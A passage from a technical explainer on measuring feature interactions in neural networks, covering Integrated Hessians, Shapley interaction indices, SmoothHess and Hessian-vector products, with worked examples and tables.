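∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

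The outer integral needs this derivative at the point a fraction β of the way to x. There, the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ shrinks to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the point at fraction α of the shorter path lies at fraction αβ of the full one. Substituting gives the formula for Integrated Hessians:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

These are the *cross terms*, and Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. The *self term* Γᵢᵢ has the same form with the diagonal entry ∂²f/∂xᵢ², plus an extra part, because xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of φᵢ's integral. The extra part is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the double integral of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the same points. By completeness, the self term and cross terms of input i add up to φᵢ, and all the terms together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

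Since α and β occur only as a product, we can write u = αβ and simplify the double integral to

∫₀¹ u ln(1/u) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + u(x − x′)) du.

A cross term is thus a weighted sum of the coupling scores along the path, multiplied by the change in each of the two inputs from its baseline value. At a fraction u of the way from the baseline to the input, the weight is u ln(1/u), which peaks at 37 percent of the way and integrates to ¼ over the path. The weight is zero at the input itself, so a flat region right around the input has little effect on the cross term.

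For x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ at (1,1) with a baseline of zero, every score on the path is −2, so the two cross terms are −2 · ¼ = −0.5 each. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero, so each self term reduces to its first-derivative part, the average of 1 − 2αβ, which is 1 − 2 · ¼ = 0.5. The four terms add up to zero, as they should, since the output is 0 at both ends of the path. But each term is nonzero, so Integrated Hessians distinguishes (1,1) from (0,0). Janizek and colleagues report the same pattern on a larger scale for their own trained network, with cross terms of −5.48 and self terms of +5.48.

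For the saturated network with two tanh units, the cross terms are about −0.28 each and the self terms +0.28. The method detects the interaction, but the value is little more than half of what it gives for the formula, even though the two functions agree at all four data points. The result depends on how the network behaves between the data points, where it was not trained.

Positive and negative coupling scores along the path can also cancel. For 4x₁x₂ − 4.5x₁²x₂, the coupling score is 4 − 9x₁, which changes sign along the path to (1,1). The weighted sum is 4 · 1/4 − 9 · 1/9 = 0, so both cross terms are zero even though the corner difference is −0.5.

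### Half of a product goes to the self terms

The function x₁x₂ is zero if either input is zero, so with a baseline of zero, neither input has any effect alone and all of the output at (1,1) should count as interaction. The score is 1 everywhere, which makes each cross term ¼. Each self term is the average of αβ, which is also ¼. The two self terms therefore assign half of a pure interaction to single inputs.

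*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) analyses how various methods divide up interactions. It defines a pure interaction of a group of inputs as a function that depends on all of them and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Every function can be split in exactly one way into a constant plus pure interactions of different groups, including groups of one. For exclusive-or with a baseline of zero, these parts are x₁, x₂ and −2x₁x₂. The two-input part equals the corner difference with the baseline and the input at opposite corners.

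For a product x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ and a baseline of zero, they show that the two cross terms together account for 2ab/(a + b)² of the output. The self terms of x₁ and x₂ account for a²/(a + b)² and b²/(a + b)². The cross terms' share is never more than half and is often much less. For x₁⁹x₂, it is 18 percent, while the self term of x₁ accounts for 81 percent.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn hold that a pure interaction of two inputs should count only towards that pair. Integrated Hessians breaks this rule by assigning part of x₁x₂ to main effects, so they propose an augmented version. It first computes the part of the output due to each single input and each pair, using outputs with all other inputs at the baseline, and assigns each part to that input or pair. It then applies the original method only to the remainder, which involves three or more inputs. A function of two inputs has no remainder, so the augmented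 version reduces to the corner difference and needs no derivatives.

Janizek and colleagues interpret an input's self term as its main effect after subtracting its interactions with all other inputs. The arithmetic is correct, because the self term equals φᵢ minus the cross terms, and the interpretation is right for an input that interacts with no others. But for x₁x₂, it assigns a main effect of ¼ to an input that has no effect on its own.

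The paper also interprets Γᵢⱼ as the part of input i's importance that is due to input j's value. This fits x₁x₂ better. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of x₁x₂/2, which depends equally on both inputs, so splitting it equally between them makes sense. The self term is then the share of x₁'s importance that is due to x₁'s own value, not the effect x₁ would have alone. In exclusive-or, for example, switching on x₁ alone raises the output by 1, but its self term is 0.5 because that term also includes a quarter of the interaction of −2.

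### Corner differences over subsets of the other inputs

The *Shapley interaction index* comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among players. Here the players are the inputs, and each is either present, at its actual value, or absent, at its baseline. To measure the interaction of i and j, choose a set S of other inputs to be present and compute the corner difference

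Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

where v is the network's output with the listed inputs present and the rest absent. The index is a weighted average of Δᵢⱼ(S) over all possible sets S. With n inputs and s of them in S, the weight is s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!. This amounts to picking the size of S at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a random set of that size.

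Exclusive-or has only two inputs, so the index at (1,1) is the corner difference of −2. This value is the same for every network that gets the four data points right, whether or not the network is saturated.

The index doesn't use derivatives of the network, but it equals an integral of mixed derivatives of another function, the *multilinear extension*, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes. Suppose each input i is present with probability zᵢ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension is the expected output as a function of these probabilities. For exclusive-or it is z₁(1 − z₂) + z₂(1 − z₁) = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, the unsaturated formula from the beginning. The mixed derivative with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ is the expected corner difference when the other inputs are present at random. Setting all probabilities to t and integrating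 this derivative from t = 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) state. According to *Faith-Shap*, integrating over the whole cube of probabilities instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index because it lacks completeness. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), Δ₁₂ is 0 without x₃ and 1 with it, so the index is the average, ½. The indices for the three pairs sum to 1.5, although the output has risen by only 1. The index is also zero for every pair in a three-way majority vote, which is 1 if at least two of three inputs are on, because Δ₁₂ is +1 if the third input is off and −1 if it is on.

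The Shapley–Taylor index is complete. It integrates the same mixed derivative with a weight of 2(1 − t), which emphasises cases where few other inputs are present. Integrated Hessians also fits this scheme when applied to the multilinear extension. Its two cross terms together then have a weight of 2t ln(1/t), which integrates to only ½. The table gives the results for inputs 1 and 2, with all inputs on and a baseline of zero.

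| Function | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index | Integrated Hessians, both cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 1/3 | 1/18 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley–Taylor index as an approximation of Integrated Hessians, but the values for x₁x₂ show that this is wrong. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020) also compared the raw Hessian, Integrated Hessians and a measure based on Shapley values on the same trained network and got completely different numbers. A statement that two inputs interact strongly therefore needs to specify the measure.

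### Simulations with known pairs

Janizek and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with known interactions. They drew ten independent inputs from a standard normal distribution and randomly chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The output was a sum of 20 terms, one for each pair, with random weights. In each of five data sets, all terms had the same form: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), xᵢxⱼ, the larger of the two inputs, or the smaller. A ReLU network learned to explain over 99 percent of the variance in the output. (ReLU networks need a smooth replacement activation function before one can compute second derivatives.)

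They compared methods with an adapted version of *remove-and-retrain*, a benchmark from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In the original benchmark, each method ranks the inputs by importance. The researchers replace the top-ranked inputs with uninformative values, train a new network on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy drops. A large drop means the method has found inputs that matter. Without retraining, accuracy might drop only because the network hadn't been trained on such altered data. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may stay high until all of them are replaced, but this can't happen with ten independent inputs.

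Removing a pair of inputs would remove their main effects along with their interaction. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ with all inputs at 1, the only interaction is between x₃ and x₄, but removing x₁ and x₂ would change the output far more. To remove only the interaction, Janizek and colleagues multiplied the chosen pair's term in the output by random noise. They retrained five networks after each removal. A faster rise in error meant that the method had ranked the pairs better.

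On all five data sets, the error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with the input Hessian at the data point, the weight-based method of Tsang and colleagues, or their later method, which averages only two squared corner differences. The two Shapley indices did as well as Integrated Hessians. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, says in its text that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method, but a figure caption already excludes the Shapley interaction index from that claim.

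This benchmark tests only the order of the pairs. For the products xᵢxⱼ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians gives every pair half of its true interaction, which leaves the order unchanged. The benchmark therefore can't settle Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's objection.

The advantage of Integrated Hessians over the input Hessian on these products also does not show that integrating along a path helps. If the network has learned the products exactly, each pair's coupling score is constant and equal to the weight of its term, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. But the size of the term in a given row also depends on xᵢxⱼ, which Integrated Hessians includes by multiplying by the distances from the baseline. Multiplying the raw score by the same distances would have produced the same ranking.

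For the other four forms, a large term does not always mean a large interaction. For example, cos(xᵢ + xⱼ) is largest when both inputs are zero. If the baseline is also zero, neither input differs from its baseline, so every measure of their interaction relative to that baseline must be zero. A method could therefore measure interactions perfectly and still not choose the pairs that raise the error fastest.

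Remove-and-retrain also gave Integrated Gradients poor results on small photographs in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). The paper concluded that properties such as completeness, which the method satisfies, do not replace benchmarks. But the benchmark may be partly responsible for these results, because according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) it favours blurry attributions, which may put methods that highlight scattered single pixels at a disadvantage.

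Janizek and colleagues also checked that their results depend on what a network has learned. They trained a tanh network on a weighted sum of the ten pairwise products of five inputs, with coefficients from 1 to 10 in magnitude. The ranking of pairs in this network had zero correlation with the rankings in a network with random weights and a network trained on shuffled outputs. This shows that the method doesn't give the same ranking for every network, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. The 2020 version adds more direct evidence from two simulated data sets with five inputs, where Integrated Hessians matched the true order of the interactions more closely than the other methods did.

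### Running times

Integrated Hessians is clearly faster than the Shapley interaction index. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on networks with five layers of 128 hidden units, computing all pairs for 1,000 data points. With 500 inputs, each pair has 2⁴⁹⁸ sets S, so they estimated the Shapley index from only 200 random samples. Even this would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, and they did not finish it.

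A rough count of the computations explains the difference. With 500 inputs there are 124,750 pairs, and computing four outputs per sample for 200 samples of each pair takes about 100 million evaluations per data point. Computing the whole input Hessian takes 500 passes at each point of the path, so 200 points would take 100,000 passes. In the paper, fewer than 300 points were enough, and often about 50 were. Graphics processors can also run many of the passes at once.

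The 2020 version reports, however, that Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods when there were few inputs. Computing the input Hessian at a single point always takes less computation, because Integrated Hessians needs the Hessian at many points.

By completeness, all the terms should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their sum can be used to check whether the number of points is large enough. This check would not detect an error that moved part of an interaction from the cross terms to the self terms, because the total would stay the same.

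### "This movie was not bad"

The paper's best-known example compares two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One is DistilBERT, a small language model first trained on a large amount of general text, and the other is a convolutional network trained only on the reviews. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, while the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence. Each network represents a word as a list of numbers, so Janizek and colleagues added up the terms for all pairs of numbers, one from each word, to get a single value for each pair of words. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. Most interactions in the convolutional network were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

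Completeness guarantees part of this contrast. The terms must add up to the change in output from the baseline, so a network that classifies the sentence as positive will tend to have more positive terms than one that classifies it as negative. Completeness does not determine which pair gets a positive term, and a reader would expect "not" and "bad" to get one. But one sentence can't show how often the expected pair does, and a plausible explanation could still be wrong about the network. Testing whether explanations are correct requires models trained on known rules.

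Another of their examples also involves saturation. DistilBERT classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81 percent confidence, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" with 99.84 percent. In the longer phrase, the negative adjectives interact positively. The output can hardly become more negative, so each extra adjective reduces the effect of the others. This interaction is real in the sense that the effects are not additive, but much of it may come from the output flattening, as with Simonsohn's mechanical interactions in buying a house.

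### The choice of baseline

Every value so far assumed a baseline of zero. The table shows the exclusive-or formula again with other baselines.

| Input | Baseline | Each cross term | Self term of x₁ | Self term of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,1) | (½,½) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The coupling score is −2 in every row, but the cross terms vary in size and sign because they include each input's difference from its baseline. If an input equals its baseline, all its cross terms are zero, as in the second row. For example, if the baseline is a black image, a black pixel never has a measured interaction with any other pixel.

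The baseline also determines what counts as a main effect. The exclusive-or formula equals ½ − 2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), so it is a pure interaction relative to (½,½). Relative to (0,0), each input also has a main effect of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero and the input contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a list of zeros for each word. An output near zero is not enough, because a photograph with tiny, carefully designed changes can also have a score near zero for what it shows, and attributions relative to it would partly reflect those changes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that some models may have no input that represents absence, so methods that need a baseline may not suit them.

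When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training data. For exclusive-or at (1,1), using the four data points as baselines gives cross terms of −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.125. On one of their simulated data sets, where the output was a sum of products, averaging over the training data ranked the interactions better than using either of two single baselines: the lowest value of every input, or one random point.

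Arithmetic can explain this result. For a product of two inputs, each cross term is proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). If the inputs are independent with an average of zero, averaging over the baselines x′ leaves xᵢxⱼ, the same as a single baseline of zero would give. The test did not include that baseline, so it shows that averaging over baselines works better than using two poor ones, but not that it works better than using a well-chosen one.

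## ReLU networks: measuring coupling where the second derivative is zero

Integrated Hessians adds up coupling scores along a path, so it needs a network whose scores are not all zero. In a ReLU network, the scores are zero at almost every point.

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. As long as the same units stay on, the network computes only weighted sums, so it is linear. A small change in the input usually switches no unit, so the same linear formula holds in a region around the input. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes the input space as filled by a finite number of such regions, all convex. Inside each one, the first derivatives are constant and the second derivatives are zero. The borders between regions have no volume, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of lying on one.

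A ReLU network can couple its inputs even when its score is zero at almost every point. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ leaves the output unchanged below the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and raises it by the same amount as x₁ above the line. The corner difference over the square from −1 to 1 is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the function is not separable, although the score is zero on both sides of the line. The proof that the score integrates to the corner difference fails because ∂f/∂x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 at the line.

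The identity holds again if the score may include spikes: infinitely narrow, infinitely tall peaks whose total equals the jump in the derivative. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example

max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) + max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2).

The network's coupling consists of a positive spike along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and an equally strong negative spike along x₁ = x₂. The square where both inputs range from −1 to 1 contains equal lengths of the two lines, so its corner difference is zero. A square that contains part of the first line and none of the second has a positive corner difference.

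In *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021) show that the Hessian of any continuous function made of linear pieces is zero except at the borders between pieces, where it has spikes that depend on the change in slope. Because the function is continuous, only the slope across a border changes. A border therefore couples two inputs if it runs at an angle to both axes. The kink of max(0, x₁) runs parallel to the x₂ axis, so it does not couple x₁ and x₂.

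Averaging exact Hessians over nearby points doesn't help, because every sampled point lies inside a region where the function is linear. The function has to be averaged first and then differentiated. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows the difference in one dimension. If max(0, z + s) is averaged over random values of z with probability density p, the second derivative of the average with respect to s is p(−s), the density at the kink, even though the second derivative at each sample is zero. When s rises by a tiny amount ds, a fraction p(−s)ds of the samples cross the kink and the slope at each of them rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope rises by p(−s)ds.

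If f is a class probability, its exact Hessian is generally not zero, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is curved. The logits contribute no coupling of their own, so the interaction comes entirely from this conversion and is the kind Simonsohn called mechanical.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), curves smoothly where ReLU has a kink. Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus, without retraining, and compute Integrated Hessians on the result. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues had made the same replacement in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) to study gradient-based explanations. *H-Sets* uses a different smooth curve, which gave less noisy explanations.

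A higher β keeps the altered network closer to the original, because softplus exceeds ReLU everywhere by at most 0.69/β, but it also makes the computation harder. For a single unit, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of path points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with β².

The score also depends on β. At the kink of max(0, x₁ + x₂), the softplus score is β/4, which is 2.5 for β = 10 and 25 for β = 100. *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025) gives β/4 as the largest second derivative softplus can have.

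Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single unit, the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient over random displacements of the input. The displacements have a nearly normal distribution, with a width proportional to 1/β. That width also depends on the unit's weights, which causes a problem. The function

(1/10) · max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂)

is the same as max(0, x₁ + x₂), but its softplus score at the kink is 2.5β, ten times as large. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* shows more generally that changing β is equivalent to rescaling the weights and constants of a softplus network. The softplus score of a ReLU network can therefore depend on how the network represents a function, whereas an exact coupling score depends only on the function.

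In a deep network, the same β smooths different units over different distances. Softplus also raises the output of every unit, which shifts the inputs of the next layer. Torop and colleagues object that smoothing each unit separately gives only coarse control and has asymmetric effects.

### SmoothHess: blurring the output

Torop and colleagues leave the network unchanged and blur its output instead. Let δ be a random displacement whose components are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The blurred function h(x) is the average of f(x + δ), and SmoothHess is the Hessian of h. (The method also allows different amounts of blur in different directions.)

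To compute it, write q for the density of δ and u for the displaced point x + δ, so that h(x) = ∫ f(u) q(u − x) du. The first derivative of h is the average of the first derivatives of f:

∂h/∂xⱼ = ∫ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(u) · q(u − x) du.

This holds for ReLU networks because f itself has no jumps. Its first derivatives do have jumps, so we cannot simply differentiate f again. But x now appears only in q, which is smooth, and the derivative of q(u − x) with respect to xᵢ is (uᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² times q(u − x). Since uᵢ − xᵢ is δᵢ, the result is

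∂²h/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = average of (δᵢ/σ²) · (∂f/∂xⱼ)(x + δ).

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives of f, which a ReLU network has at almost every point.

The average of gradients times displacements equals the average of the exact second derivative if the first derivatives have no jumps. This follows from Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions. The equality fails for a ReLU network, because its first derivatives jump and the average of its exact second derivative is zero. Torop and colleagues prove that the average of gradients times displacements is still the Hessian of the blurred function.

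Because δᵢ has variance σ², the average is the slope of the straight line that best fits ∂f/∂xⱼ as a function of δᵢ. The slope is positive if the effect of xⱼ tends to be larger where xᵢ is larger. It measures the same thing as a coupling score, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

In practice, one draws n random displacements δ⁽¹⁾, …, δ⁽ⁿ⁾, computes the gradient at each displaced point and takes the average:

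Ĥᵢⱼ = (1/n) · sum over k of (δᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾/σ²) · (∂f/∂xⱼ)(x + δ⁽ᵏ⁾).

With a finite sample, Ĥᵢⱼ and Ĥⱼᵢ differ slightly, so the last step is to average the two. The same gradients also give the gradient of h, an established measure called SmoothGrad, with little extra computation.

Torop and colleagues found that pairing each δ with −δ can make the estimate converge faster. This is probably because a constant slope contributes noise proportional to δᵢ, which cancels exactly within each pair.

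### How the blur sets the size of the score

For max(0, x₁ + x₂) at the origin, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 if δ₁ + δ₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is positive half the time, and δ₁ averages 0.56σ in those cases. The blurred score is therefore ½ · 0.56σ/σ² = 0.28/σ, which is 2.8 for σ = 0.1 and 0.28 for σ = 1.

Let z = x₁ + x₂, and let s = √2 · σ be the standard deviation of δ₁ + δ₂. Away from the kink, the blurred unit is zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) derives the same formula for ReLU units with random noise on their inputs. Differentiating the formula twice gives a score of φ(z/s)/s.

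| Point | Gaussian blur, σ = 0.1 | Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.82 | 0.28 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.04 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A wider blur lowers the score at the kink but raises it at (0.5, 0.5), because the blur around that point now reaches the kink. This can change the ranking of pairs. Suppose one pair of inputs has this kink at the data point, and another pair has a kink twice as strong at the distance in the last row. The first pair scores higher at σ = 0.1, by 2.82 to 0.00, but the second scores higher at σ = 1, by 0.44 to 0.28.

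The user can make the same kink score 2.8 or 0.28 by changing σ, and this dependence on σ is a property of the kink. The corner difference divided by the area also depends on scale. Over a square with sides of length w centred on the kink, the corner difference is w, so the average score is w/w² = 1/w. For x₁x₂, by contrast, the blurred score is 1 for every σ. At the kink, the rate at which the effect of one input changes with the other is finite only when measured over a specified distance.

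For some functions, the coupling score should even change sign with the distance over which it is measured. Torop and colleagues trained a network on data from a function whose coupling score is 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 1 for σ between 0.01 and 0.3, then fell towards −5 as σ approached 1. The softplus score did not reproduce this pattern as β varied. Because the function jumps at the boundary, the network could not learn it exactly, so 1 and −5 are only approximate references for the network's own scores.

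Dependence on σ is therefore acceptable if the user reports σ and has a reason for choosing it, such as measurement error or the size of a change under consideration. It also helps to multiply the score by σ², which gives the interaction in units of the output for moves of size σ. For the kink, this is 0.028 at σ = 0.1 and 0.28 at σ = 1, so larger moves have a larger joint effect, as expected.

Often there is no such reason. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptGrad* that users of SmoothGrad often set σ by hand or by a rule of thumb, and they link noise in its results to samples outside the valid range of inputs. A wide blur can also give the wrong sign. In the saturated exclusive-or network, the corner difference of the four data points is −2, but the blurred score at (1,1) with σ = 0.5 is +0.26. About 77 percent of the blur lies outside the square whose corners are the data points,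 where training did not determine the output.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the term "explanation gap" for the difference between explaining a smoothed network and explaining the original. They propose training with a smoothed ReLU from the start, so that the network they explain is the one in use. On three image data sets, more smoothing during training made the networks' gradients less noisy. They did not study second derivatives.

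Many newer networks use smooth activation functions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests several such image models alongside ResNet101, which uses ReLU, and describes Gaussian smoothing as the standard remedy for ReLU. Smooth activations make the exact Hessian available, but the size of the input change still matters. A softplus unit with β = 1,000 has an exact score of 250 at its bend and almost zero a short distance away, and neither number is much use for measuring coupling over input changes of ordinary size.

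### Tests with known scores and image classifiers

In the clearest test of SmoothHess, Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on the function Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants, and measured the score at the origin. Smoothing that weights all directions equally should give the average of the four values, (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5. The kinks between quadrants run along the axes, so they add no coupling.

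SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for σ between roughly 0.06 and 1. At smaller σ, it picked up small irregularities in the network. The softplus score passed through 2.5 only briefly, at some β between 100 and about 3,000. These results confirm that the estimator works and that softplus weights the quadrants unequally. But 2.5 is the right score only if the quadrants should be weighted equally, because the function has no single coupling score at the origin.

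For image classifiers the true scores are unknown, so Torop and colleagues tested how well the derivatives predict the network's output. They approximated the output near an image x by

f(x) + (gradient) · v + ½ v · (Hessian) · v,

where v is the change in the image, and measured the mean squared error over all changes up to a given length. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The errors below are for the logit of the predicted class and changes of length up to 1.

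| Derivatives used | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian blur, gradient only | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian blur, gradient and Hessian | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |

Adding the Hessian to the blurred gradient cut the error by a factor of four to six. SmoothHess also had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set, output (a logit or an internal unit) and maximum length, even though its search covered only three values of σ for each combination, compared with over a hundred values of β for softplus. On CIFAR10 with the much deeper ResNet101, the error was 0.0069 for SmoothHess and 0.017 for softplus.

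However, the comparison favours SmoothHess by design. If the changes v come from the same normal distribution as the blur, the blurred gradient and Hessian are exactly those of the quadratic function that best fits f. With many inputs, nearly all samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lie at a distance close to σ√d from its mean, where d is the number of inputs. Torop and colleagues used this to match σ to the test. The low errors show that the estimates describe the network well at that scale, but they don't test the score of any individual pair.

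The best β for the MNIST logit was 400, 200 and 95 for maximum lengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. These values are roughly inversely proportional to the maximum length, although the paper calls the relationship roughly proportional. Choosing β therefore also sets the scale, though less directly.

Another experiment used the approximations to find small changes that would make a classifier change its answer. Changes based on SmoothHess were the most effective, or tied for most effective, in 14 of 15 settings. But the Hessian added little to the blurred gradient. On CIFAR10, changes of length 0.4 left 15 percent of predictions unchanged with the Hessian and 17 percent without it, a difference of four images out of 200. The exact gradient left 34 percent unchanged. For changes of length 1, the blurred gradient alone did better, leaving no predictions unchanged, while 4.5 percent were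 unchanged when the Hessian was added.

The exact Hessian of the class probability, which contains only mechanical interaction, was a poor substitute. Combined with the exact gradient, it beat the blurred gradient alone in only one of the 15 settings.

### A network that reads breathing tests

Torop and colleagues also applied SmoothHess to spirometry, a test in which patients blow into a device that records the volume of exhaled air over time. Clinics normally discard recordings interrupted by coughing. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 80 percent of 8,721 such recordings to predict FEV₁, the largest volume a patient can exhale in one second. Each recording had 300 inputs, one for every 50 milliseconds. The researchers grouped these into half-second intervals and looked at how the first interval interacted with the others.

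One patient coughed within the first four seconds, which left a plateau in the curve. The first half-second had a fairly small gradient and interacted most strongly with that plateau. For another patient, who had no detectable cough in the first four seconds, the first half-second had a large gradient and weaker interactions. This fits the medical expectation that a cough changes how one should read the rest of the curve, but two recordings are too few to tell how often the network behaves this way.

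Comparing two architectures is a better check, because a network's design limits which inputs it can easily combine. In a network with narrow convolutions, which process only a short stretch of the recording at a time, the interactions were mostly between nearby moments. With wide convolutions, they extended over much longer intervals.

### Computational limits and later work

The main limitation Torop and colleagues state is the size of the Hessian. With d inputs, each sample requires one gradient and about d² multiplications, and the result has d² entries. For typical ImageNet photographs, d² is about 10¹⁰. They suggest estimating only the strongest directions of the Hessian. To measure one input's interactions, a single row is enough, which takes only d multiplications per sample.

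The estimate's accuracy also depends on the number of samples. Torop and colleagues prove that, for a fixed function and blur, a number roughly proportional to d is enough to reach a given accuracy. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many samples. A narrow blur can add noise, because the factor δᵢ/σ² is typically of size 1/σ. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) describes this trade-off for Hessians estimated from function values, where narrowing the blur brings the blurred Hessian closer to the true one, if one exists, but increases the variance of the estimate.

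Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, avoid sampling the whole network by computing average derivatives at its nonlinear units. They report a speedup of more than a hundredfold for SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad does not measure coupling. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* names SmoothHess as a possible replacement for its softplus step. Its scores are compared across a whole data set, so using SmoothHess would require one choice of blur that suits every input and data point.

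## Image classifiers: finding groups of pixels that act together

A typical image classifier takes photographs of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 150,528 inputs and about 11.3 billion pairs of inputs. At four bytes per entry, the full input Hessian for one photograph would take up about 90 gigabytes. But software can compute the row for one input without computing the rest of the matrix.

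### One row at a time

The tool for this is the *Hessian-vector product*. Choose a number vᵢ for every input, multiply each first derivative by its number and add up the results:

v₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + v₂ · ∂f/∂x₂ + … + vₙ · ∂f/∂xₙ.

This sum is a single number that depends on the image, so one more backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to all inputs. The derivative with respect to xⱼ is the sum of vᵢ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over all i, which is the j-th entry of the product of the Hessian and v. Setting v to 1 for one input and 0 for the rest gives that input's row of the Hessian. Setting v to 1 for every pixel of a dog's ear and 0 elsewhere gives each input's total score with the ear, and takes the same amount of computation.

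In theory, a product takes a fixed multiple of the time needed to compute f, however many inputs there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the multiple at about 12, and a post on ICLR Blogposts puts it at roughly four. In the post's measurements on three common networks, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient with the software library JAX. With PyTorch, it took four or five times as long on two of the networks. These measurements are for derivatives with respect to the weights, but the procedure for inputs is the same. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about five seconds per product for a network with 23 million weights and a batch of 128 images, without a graphics processor.

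Computing the full table would still take 25 minutes per photograph, at a hundredth of a second for each of its 150,528 products. Knowing the Hessian's structure can reduce the number of products needed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats each product as a measurement and proposes choosing several directions v that together reveal a structured Hessian. Suppose each pixel interacts only with pixels at most five rows and five columns away. Then v can be 1 at every eleventh pixel across and down, since the neighbourhoods of those pixels don't overlap, and 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 products give the whole table. A classifier's logit usually combines distant parts of the image, so this shortcut rarely applies exactly.

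### How H-Sets builds a set

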